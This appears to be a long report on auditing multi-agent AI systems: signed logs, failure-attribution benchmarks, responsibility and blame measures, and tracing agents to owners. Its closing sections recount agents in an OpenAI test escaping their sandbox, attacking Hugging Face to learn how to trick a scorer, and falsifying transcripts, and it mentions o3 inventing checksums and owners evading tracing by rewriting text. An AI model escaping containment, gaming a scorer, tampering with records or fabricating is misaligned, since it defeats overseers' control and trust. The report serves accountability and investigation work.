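The page that the research agent read at 13:59 may have changed or disappeared by the time the auditor looks, and a new web search may return different results. The auditor therefore has to rerun the model on the saved inputs instead of letting it use the tools again. If the company kept only hashes of those inputs, the auditor could confirm that a copy is genuine but would have to find the copy elsewhere.

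An auditor would lack a suitable reference implementation even if the model always gave the same answer. A witness in PeerReview can treat any departure from the reference program as a fault because that program defines correct behaviour, but no program defines which login limit the research agent should find. The auditor could use the agent's own model as the reference, but if the model misread a table the first time, it may misread it again. The outputs would then match, and the auditor would clear the agent. If the rerun gave 10 instead, the auditor would learn only that the model sometimes answers differently.

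### What record keeping costs

Zhou tested a system that combines certificates, replay checks and a signed log on a group of agents that made real calls to a language model. In the first version of the paper, the system added about 10.8 milliseconds (0.12%) to each run of the whole group, detected all five attacks and raised no false alarms. In a later version, it added about 10 milliseconds to runs of roughly 60 seconds, about nine-tenths of it spent writing the log. It detected all seven attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%.

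Zhou designed the system, tested it and chose the attacks. Most of the attacks change something that the system directly compares, such as the agent's list of tools or the hashes in the log, so a perfect score is not surprising. The system doesn't block false information that an attacker plants in the text an agent reads, and the log only helps investigators trace it afterwards.

The low overhead is easier to believe because other tests of similar methods agree. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), isolating the agent, signing its tokens and writing the log took about 18 milliseconds in total, while having a language model judge each request took about 966. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared checking only the previous agent's signature with checking every signature since the job began. Both took so little time compared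 with the language model calls that the paper recommends checking every signature. For large systems, *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reports a logging service that stored 284,000 records a second on one processor core, with less than one byte of cryptographic data per record.

The larger burdens are storage and the time people spend reading the records. Zhou's log uses only about 250 bytes per entry because it stores hashes of messages instead of the messages. An investigator also needs the prompts and web pages, which take up far more space.

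### The agent's own explanation

If the company asked the research agent why it wrote 1,000, the answer would probably be plausible, but it would be weak evidence. The model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, without a reliable record of its own computation to consult. If it made up the figure, it may also make up a source, as o3 made up checksums in the AI Village.

Notes that the agent wrote before it acted are somewhat better evidence, because it could not have adapted them to a known outcome. But they may still omit whatever influenced the choice. For example, if the company scored the agent on customer complaints, the agent might have written only about security guidance. An agent misled by a web page may have repeated the page's argument as its own reasoning.

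An explanation is most useful when it includes something the company can check. If the agent claims it took the figure from a security guide, the log of fetched pages will show whether it opened one. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) automates this by comparing an agent's claims with a record of what happened. With 1,000 events on record, a check took 1.46 milliseconds. A claim such as "1,000 seemed reasonable" can't be checked this way because there is no event to compare it with. The company should therefore store explanations separately from records of actions and label them as the agent's claims.

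### How long to keep the records

The intruder got into the customers' accounts some weeks after the research agent saved the number. If the company deleted its logs after 14 days, it would have lost the evidence before anyone knew there was a problem. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping log entries for months at least. Proof already extracted from a PeerReview log stays valid after the log is deleted, but evidence found later may have no log entries to support it.

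The law may also require the company to keep records. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to retain the logs. According to Zhao, these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some in hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A set of agents that builds login pages would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes. It also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

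Keeping a complete log forever would create a different risk, because it may contain personal data, confidential documents and details of access tokens that would attract thieves. But deleting old entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the sensitive content separately and calculates each entry's hash from a hash of that content. The company can then erase the content without breaking the chain.

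After the erasure, an investigator could still prove that the research agent had saved a value at 14:02 and had permission to do so, but could no longer read the web page the value was based on. The company should therefore keep an action's inputs for as long as a fault in the action could go unnoticed. For a security setting, that means while the setting is in use and for some months afterwards.

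## Finding which agent caused a failure

After a failure, the company has to work out which of its five agents to repair. It may be unable to do so for three reasons. The record may be incomplete, so nobody can tell what information an agent had when it acted. The record may be complete but so long and complicated that the investigator overlooks the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable.

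Better logs help mainly with the first problem. Since 2025, researchers have worked mostly on the second, by testing whether language models can find the error in a failed run from its log.

### Two rules for choosing the decisive step

In these tests, a model receives the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. Most of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. It defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If a run contains several such errors, the model has to name the earliest.

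This rule picks out the research agent for the login page, because the page would have been safe if that agent had written 10. Rejecting the page at review would have prevented the break-in too, but the review came later.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, the rule treats the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, and attributes the failure to the missed check. It therefore attributes the failure to the review agent if checking the limit was part of that agent's job. The same answer about the same log could be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

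Researchers usually report two scores. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Agents often act several times in a run, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore calls agent-level accuracy the coarser measure.

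### From output logs to full traces

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-designed system. When the benchmark was released, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for the failure was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right in only 14.2%.

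Finding the agent responsible was difficult partly because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. TraceElephant has 220 failed runs from three systems. Each run comes with the agents' full inputs, their tool logs, the system's configuration and design, and a working copy of the system that investigators can rerun.

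The researchers then hid parts of this record from the same attribution method:

| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither of these | 54% | 17% |

Hiding the inputs alone cut step-level accuracy by more than a third, which is a good reason for the company to store what its agents read. The method was also given the correct answer to each task. Without it, the method found the step that caused the failure in 26% of runs. An investigator often won't have the correct answer either, since a wrong answer may be the only sign that something went wrong.

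People labelled both benchmarks by hand, which limits their size. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs because it generates its own failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases in which the injected error turned success into failure, so the cause is known.

### The best scores so far

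*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared many methods on all three benchmarks. The table shows the highest score in that comparison, regardless of method.

| Benchmark | Failed runs in the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed system | 58 | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 126 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
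| TraceElephant | 220 | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 69.4% | 72.4% |

No method has all eight top scores, but the one that Su and colleagues propose has four. It combines a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with surrounding software. Another model rewrote this software over ten rounds while the small model trained on its own successful attempts.

Large recent models usually fail to identify the step that caused a failure when given the log. The five that Su and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, found the right step in 3% to 12% of the hand-designed system's runs and 11% to 22% of the others, little better than the original result from 2025.

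The comparison is limited because Su and colleagues ran it themselves, copied some scores from other papers, and did not test the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. With only 58 runs, a measured accuracy of 29.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 42%. On Who&When Pro, finding the right step also identifies the right agent, so step accuracy should not exceed agent accuracy, yet Qwen3.8-Max scored 72.4% on steps and 65.0% on agents. The two scores probably cover different runs or follow different scoring rules.

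A tool that identifies the wrong agent in 30% of failures can help a person decide where to look first, but the company shouldn't let it revoke an agent's permissions automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that records keep automated proposals separate from attributions that someone has signed, and accepts a tentative automated label for minor, temporary failures.

### Reading the log and drawing a graph

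The simplest method gives a model the whole log at once and asks it to find the cause of the failure. Chen and colleagues found the right step this way in 28% of runs. Accuracy fell to 17% when the model went through the log one step at a time, and to 13% when it repeatedly narrowed the search to half of the log. An agent that could move around the log and look things up did slightly better than a single reading, at 30%. It also has an advantage when a log is too long for a model to read at once. For such logs, *SAFARI* gives the model tools to read and search parts of the log, and a memory for what it has found.

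Other methods first turn the log into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that used its output. For the login page, arrows would run from the research agent's entry to the code, then to the review, then to the deployment. An investigator can then follow the arrows back from the break-in instead of reading the whole log in order. This helps because the effects of an error usually become visible several handoffs after the error was made.

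Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed one such method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, this method, using MiniMax-2.5, found the step that caused the failure in 17.0% of the hand-designed system's runs and 37.3% of the others. FALAT, which also traces dependencies, reached 25.9% and 46.0% with the same model. The model's successor, MiniMax-M3, reached only 10.3% and 17.5% when it simply read the logs.

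A graph of which agents used each other's work doesn't, on its own, show which agent made a mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. In the graph, the program and the agent that misread its output would be equally connected to the wrong answer.

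Guo and colleagues therefore examine the handoffs between agents. For each step, a model estimates how likely it is that the step relied on each earlier one. The method keeps at most two likely sources per step and asks the model how the receiving agent used each one. The agent may have used the source faithfully, misinterpreted it, adopted an unverified claim as fact, passed on an existing error, or repaired one. The method then uses the whole log and these findings to pick the decisive step. It can pick any step, even one that raised no concern at its handoff, because an early mistake may have been corrected later and a harmful one may have gone unnoticed.

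On 1,228 failed runs, this approach found the right step more often than a single reading of the log did, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the set of runs. Adding only the graph gave mixed results. Adding the findings about the handoffs raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets where the researchers tested the parts separately. These modest gains support the idea that investigators should look at what an agent did with its input as well as where the input came from.

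### Replaying the run with one step changed

Even a careful reading of the log only suggests what caused the failure, so the company would test that explanation with counterfactual replay. It would restore its agents to their state at 14:02, change the research agent's entry from 1,000 to 10, and rerun the rest of the job in a test environment. If the new page locks accounts after ten wrong passwords, the failure depended on that entry.

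One replay proves little, because language models behave partly at random. If the job would have succeeded 40% of the time with nothing changed, then 40% of replays will succeed even after an irrelevant correction. The company therefore needs to run the job several times with the correction and several times without it, and compare:

effect of a step = P(success | step corrected) − P(success | step left as it was)

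Suppose the page is safe in 18 of 20 replays with the correction and in 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, far too large to attribute to chance.

Someone also has to decide what the corrected step should be. Replacing 1,000 with 10 assumes that the research agent could have found the right number. If it should have answered "unknown" instead, the replay has to show what the other agents would have done next. The intake agent might have asked Dana, or the coding agent might have made up a number.

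In TraceElephant, replay raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of six or seven runs out of 220. When the method wasn't given the correct answers to the tasks, replay raised accuracy from 26.1% to 27.6%. The gains are probably small partly because the method replays only steps already picked out as possible causes from the log, so it can't find a cause that isn't among them. Replay also requires saved inputs and tools that the company can safely run again, so it is often impossible for an agent that has sent real emails or used an outside service.

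Replay can also produce training examples. *AgenTracer* uses replays and planted faults to label failed runs automatically, then trains a small model on the labeled runs. On the Who&When benchmark, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Planted errors are convenient for training and testing, but they can leave traces that natural errors lack. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) looked for shortcuts that would let a program score well without comparing one step with another, and found them in three benchmarks, including Who&When Pro.

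One part of that benchmark contains 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. ALFAgent normally writes down its reasoning, but the method used to inject errors made the reasoning stop after the faulty step. A program that always picked the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time, without analyzing what the reasoning said. GPT-4.1 read the logs and identified it 58.8% of the time.

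Models trained on these runs learned the shortcut. They scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the runs, lost about 4 points. An organisation that chose its attribution tool by the initial score would have picked one of the trained models.

In another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple program that looked only at the words of each step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two tied overall only because about two-thirds of the failures were planted. GPT-4.1 would be much more useful to a company whose agents' errors arise naturally.

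These results cast some doubt on the high scores for Who&When Pro. The failures in Who&When and TraceElephant arose naturally, so scores on those benchmarks are better evidence of how a tool would perform in real investigations, even though the benchmarks are small. The company should test any such tool on its own past failures with known causes before relying on it.

### Three experts and the same log

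All of these benchmarks assume that a failed run has one correct attribution. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that it often has several. They hired three experts to examine 289 logs independently, with no guidance on what a good strategy would have been. Each expert recorded whether each step contributed to the failure and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead.

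The experts disagreed about where a run had gone wrong in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

The researchers kept the experts' disagreements by ranking the steps of each run from those that all three experts marked to those that only one marked. They also report that language models, when sampled several times, find many of the same steps as the experts and give similar reasons. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by marking reasonable answers as wrong.

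They are probably partly right, but a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match one of the experts. TraceElephant's results also show that missing information makes the task harder, regardless of how good the labels are.

How much experts disagree also depends on the work and on the question put to them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for long programming tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues report 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents on a similar measure. Annotators in both studies looked for one decisive error, while the experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark any number of steps, which leaves more room to disagree.

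For the login page, one expert might mark the entry of 1,000 as the cause. Another might say the coding agent should have questioned a number so far outside normal practice, and a third that the review agent failed at its only job. All three views are reasonable, and each suggests a useful repair. But the company would struggle to justify penalizing, say, the research agent's supplier based on one expert's view or a single answer from a model. It should ask several people separately, record the standard each applied, and treat a step as the agreed cause only if they converge on it.

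### Two errors that were both necessary

Sometimes the experts agree on the facts and still can't name one agent as the cause. Suppose the review agent would have stopped the page if it had checked the limit. Then preventing either the research agent's wrong number or the review agent's missed check would have prevented the break-in.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way of dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let v(S) be 1 if the harm occurs when only the agents in the group S make their errors, and 0 if it doesn't. Here:

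- v(nobody) = 0
- v(research agent) = 0, because the review agent catches the wrong number
- v(review agent) = 0, because there is nothing to catch
- v(both) = 1

If the errors are added one at a time, the harm occurs only when the second error is added, so that error brings it about. The review agent's error comes second in one of the two possible orders and the research agent's in the other, so each agent gets a share of one half.

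For n agents, the share of agent i is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the difference i makes when it joins S.

Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill. But an agent's share depends on how many others were involved. If the company had installed a second reviewer and it had also missed the number, all three errors would have been necessary and the agents would have equal shares. The research agent's share would fall from 50% to 33%, although it had done the same thing.

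### Two errors that were each sufficient

In another version of the story, the research agent writes 1,000 as the limit on wrong passwords, and the coding agent independently writes code that mistakenly resets the count after every attempt. Either error alone would let the intruder keep guessing. If the company replays the job with the correct limit, the page is still unsafe because the count still resets, and repairing only the counter would still allow 1,000 guesses.

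No single correction turns the run into a success, so replaying it with one step changed would not identify either agent as the cause. Under Who&When's definition, the run has no decisive error.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern dealt with cases like this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They measure how far an agent is from making the difference. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent, then its degree of responsibility is:

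1 / (k + 1)

For the research agent, k is 1 because removing the coding agent's mistake makes the outcome depend on the number in the settings file. The research agent's responsibility is therefore one half, and by the same reasoning so is the coding agent's.

The Shapley value is also one half for each agent here, because whichever error comes first causes the harm. It is therefore the same as in the case with the missed review, but Chockler and Halpern's measure differs. In the earlier case, the outcome already depended on each agent, so k was 0 and each agent's responsibility was 1.

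| Case | Does fixing one agent prevent the harm? | Shapley share of each | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number and missed review, both necessary | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Wrong number and broken counter, each sufficient | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three research agents vote, and all choose 1,000 | No | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a majority needs two votes. If one agent had voted for 10, the result would have depended on each of the other two, so k is again 1.

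Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They add up to 2 in the first row and 1.5 in the last, so the company can't use them to divide a bill. They are more useful for planning repairs. A responsibility of 1 means that correcting that agent alone would have prevented the harm, while a lower figure means that another fault would still have caused it.

Both measures require knowing what would have happened in each case. The company can find out by replaying the job with different combinations of errors corrected, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional suspect. Five suspects give 32 combinations, so replaying each combination 20 times takes 640 runs.

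### When no step was wrong

Finding the cause is even harder when a failure results from several agents' choices combined. Suppose the research agent had set the limit at 20 login attempts, because customers often mistype their passwords. The coding agent lets locked accounts reopen after 15 minutes, so that customers don't have to phone the helpdesk. Each choice is defensible, but together they allow an intruder 20 guesses every 15 minutes, or 1,920 a day, for each account.

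An investigator won't find a decisive error. Halving the limit would have halved the number of guesses, and keeping accounts locked for an hour would have cut it by three-quarters, but neither original setting was a mistake.

The company can still calculate each agent's share. If it takes 10 attempts and a one-hour lock as normal, an intruder would have 240 guesses a day, so the two changes added 1,680. Raising the limit first adds 240 guesses, and shortening the lock then adds 1,440. In the opposite order, shortening the lock adds 720 and raising the limit adds 960. Each agent's Shapley share is the average of what its change adds in the two orders, which is 600 guesses for the research agent, which raised the limit, and 1,080 for the coding agent, which shortened the lock.

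These figures depend on what the company regards as normal. If it had always allowed 20 attempts, the research agent's share would be zero. The figures also don't show anything to repair in either agent. The company lacked a limit on the agents' combined effect, such as a maximum number of wrong passwords per account per day, and an agent or person responsible for checking it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit for explaining a failure. The fault may lie in the connection between two components, or outside the agents altogether. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of agents using outside tools and set 12 aside because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A tool that must always name an agent would have wrongly blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

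### Causing a fault and deserving blame for it

The coding agent built the unsafe page. If it had refused to use the number, there would have been no break-in, so it was a cause of the harm, and its degree of responsibility was 1. That does not mean it did anything wrong. It received the number from a verified colleague whose job was to find such numbers, and perhaps nothing about the entry gave it a reason for doubt.

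Chockler and Halpern keep the two apart. Responsibility depends on what actually happened, and blame on what the agent could have expected when it acted. They define the degree of blame as the responsibility the agent would expect to bear, averaged over the situations it considered possible:

blame = Σ P(s) × responsibility in situation s

They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have none. But each person pulls the trigger knowing there is a one in ten chance of killing the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of one tenth.

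Suppose 2% of the research agent's figures are wrong, and no later check would catch a wrong one. When the coding agent relies on a figure, its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, even if that figure turns out to be wrong. If the entry was labeled "unverified", and 30% of such entries are wrong, the degree of blame rises to 0.3 for the same action and the same harm, because the label warned the coding agent that the figure might be wrong.

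An agent shouldn't escape blame just because it failed to notice a warning. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if we consider only what the doctor knew. A lawyer would reply that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high by that standard. Chockler and Halpern's formula for degree of blame works with either standard, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

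Guo and colleagues face the same choice when they label handoffs. They count adopting an unverified claim as introducing an error, but passing on an existing error as inheriting one. The coding agent could fall into either category, depending on whether it should have checked the number first.

A company can settle much of this in advance by writing down what each agent must check and what it may take on trust. If the company instructed the review agent to compare security settings with a published guideline, the agent failed to do its job when it approved the code. If the company instructed it only to confirm that the code read the settings file and passed its tests, the agent did its job, and the company should rewrite the instructions because repairing the agent would achieve nothing.

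## Tracing an agent to an accountable person or organisation

Once the company finds that the research agent caused the break-in, it knows what to repair. But the agent can't compensate the customers whose accounts the intruder opened, so they need a person or organisation that can.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

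Moffatt knew whom to claim against because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website. An agent that sends an email or opens someone else's database may leave nothing that identifies its owner. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

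### Where the trail breaks inside a company

Shared credentials, described earlier, are the most familiar break in the link between an agent and an accountable person. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations in one survey ran agents under shared or generic accounts, 36% gave agents their own identities, and 31% ran agents under a human user's identity (organisations could give more than one answer). When an agent runs under a user's identity, the log names that user, who may not be the person accountable for what the agent did.

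When an agent serves several people, the log can attribute an action to the wrong person even if every credential is valid. Suppose Dana asks for her login page on the same afternoon that Omar, who runs the helpdesk, asks for fewer locked accounts. The intake agent combines the overlapping requests into one job for the research agent. The job's token names only Dana, so the log attributes the limit of 1,000 to her, although Omar's request may have been the reason for it. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge as well as run in a chain. The company should either keep such requests in separate jobs or record every request behind a merged job.

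Some agents have no owner on record. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, published a survey in April in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes the result as "retirement debt", meaning agents that outlast their purpose and keep their permissions.

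An agent can also keep running after its creator leaves the company. If the engineer who set up the research agent leaves in March and the register lists only her, by November the company has nobody who can explain why it scored the agent on customer complaints. The register should list a post, such as head of web security, as well as the person who currently holds it. When the personnel system records a departure, the departing person's agents should pass to a named successor, and an agent without one should be unable to renew its token.

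### How many organisations can trace an action

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions across all their environments, such as public clouds and their own data centres. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could in none, and 16% were unsure.

Strata, the identity software company that commissioned the survey, describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a "human sponsor". The alliance's article, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses the weaker wording "to a human or system". A company that traces an action to a shared login such as `build-bot` has traced it to a system, but may still not know who is answerable for it. If some respondents counted such cases, fewer than 28% can trace actions to a person.

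The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells products for the problem the survey identified, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points around the 28% figure. Only 40% of the organisations already had agents in production, so some respondents were presumably describing pilots or plans.

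The survey is reasonable evidence that most organisations had gaps in late 2025, but it can't establish whether the true share was 20%, 28% or 35%. The result is at least consistent with another answer, that only 21% kept an up-to-date register of their agents. The other two surveys have similar conflicts of interest, because the companies that commissioned them sell identity products. Token Security commissioned the one on unknown agents, and Aembit commissioned the one on shared accounts, which the alliance published as *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026).

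### Searching the model vendor's logs

Someone outside the company can't look in its register, and may not know which company to ask. But many capable agents rely on a model that runs on a vendor's computers, and the vendor records each call under a customer account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to use those records to trace an unregistered agent.

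Suppose an agent whose job is to stop customers from cancelling has started to harass a woman with guilt-laden messages, and she can't tell who runs it. She reports it to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority then does the following:

1. It replies to the agent in her conversation and includes a marker, such as an invented reference code. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the vendor's log.
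2. It sends the code and the time of the reply to each vendor that might host the model.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time. A match leads to an account.
4. The vendor can warn the account holder or suspend the account. If the law requires it, the vendor can also give the authority the holder's details.

The vendor runs the search, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to leave the marker somewhere the agent is likely to go next. If the authority guesses the wrong place, it gets no evidence, though it doesn't incriminate anyone.

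In tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response that reached the model. Ordinary processing can remove a code before it reaches the model, for instance when an agent summarises a web page first. An owner who wants to avoid detection can also destroy the code by rewriting all incoming text.

For that situation, Chocron and colleagues use traits of the content that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech. Many conversations contain an angry caller, but far fewer contain a particular combination of five traits within a few minutes. The authority picks the combination at random and keeps it secret. The vendor then uses a classifier to find sessions with at least three of the five traits for conversations, or at least four for web pages and hacking exercises.

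| Type of session | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the agent's owner knows every trait the authority might use, but not which five it picked. This defeats the search in most short conversations but also damages the messages the agent needs. In a test with nine traits, the rewriting removed 28% of named entities (such as people and places) and 27% of numbers, but the search still found 84.7% of the conversations.

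Even a low rate of wrong matches is a problem, because a vendor has so many sessions to search. If 10,000 conversations are active at the time, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches along with the right one. A stricter test, with six of nine traits, reduced the rate to 0.20%, or 20 wrong matches, but found only 79.0% of marked conversations. The authority could instead repeat the search with a new set of traits. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two wrong matches would remain, and the search would still find 93% of marked conversations. With either method, a match is enough to justify investigating an account but not yet suspending it.

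Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, not on a vendor's production logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to detect.

The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. A malicious owner can escape it by switching to a downloadable model, and loses less capability in the switch as those models improve. The method also assumes that the vendor is honest and keeps accurate logs. And the account holder isn't necessarily the principal. If the account belongs to a firm that sells agents to thousands of customers, someone has to search that firm's records as well.

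### How OpenAI found out that the agents were its own

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tested whether agents could be traced across organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Agents that should have had no contact with one another or with the internet escaped those limits and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed an intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. But according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model the agents used or whether a vendor hosted that model.

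OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon afterwards as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the date as 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day, Willison reports, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI acknowledged this publicly on 21 July.

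The link therefore came from OpenAI's investigation of its own systems and its exchange with Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew much about what the agents had done but had no standard way to find their owner. A less careful or more secretive owner might have stayed unknown for much longer. OpenAI could also have found out earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June.

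An investigator who followed the agents' internet traffic might have reached another victim before reaching OpenAI. Axios reports that the agents had also got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, and reached the internet partly through it.

A vendor search might have saved several days. The marker can be any sufficiently distinctive text that the agent read, whether or not the authority planted it. Hugging Face could have given vendors the name of an internal file the agents had opened and the time they opened it. It would have had to ask several vendors, though, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts.

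### What the investigators could establish

By 20 July, OpenAI knew that it was the principal, because it had developed the models and was running the test. Working out what each agent had done took far longer. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models because there was far too much material for them to read themselves.

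The evidence for collective conduct is strong. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

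The researchers could also trace some turning points to individual agents, including the one that set up the main board, the one that found the first working credentials, and one of the main coordinators. That coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. These findings help engineers understand how the agents organised themselves. Dividing the harm into 700 shares would be pointless for accountability, because the same company would be responsible for every share.

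Some agents had tried to alter the evidence, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The entries that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. METR found no agent that had erased its earlier record, but could not rule this out. It also thinks agents probably did not change the message board in any important way. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not make the copy that the researchers used until 20 July.

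Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board during the main week. METR couldn't explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

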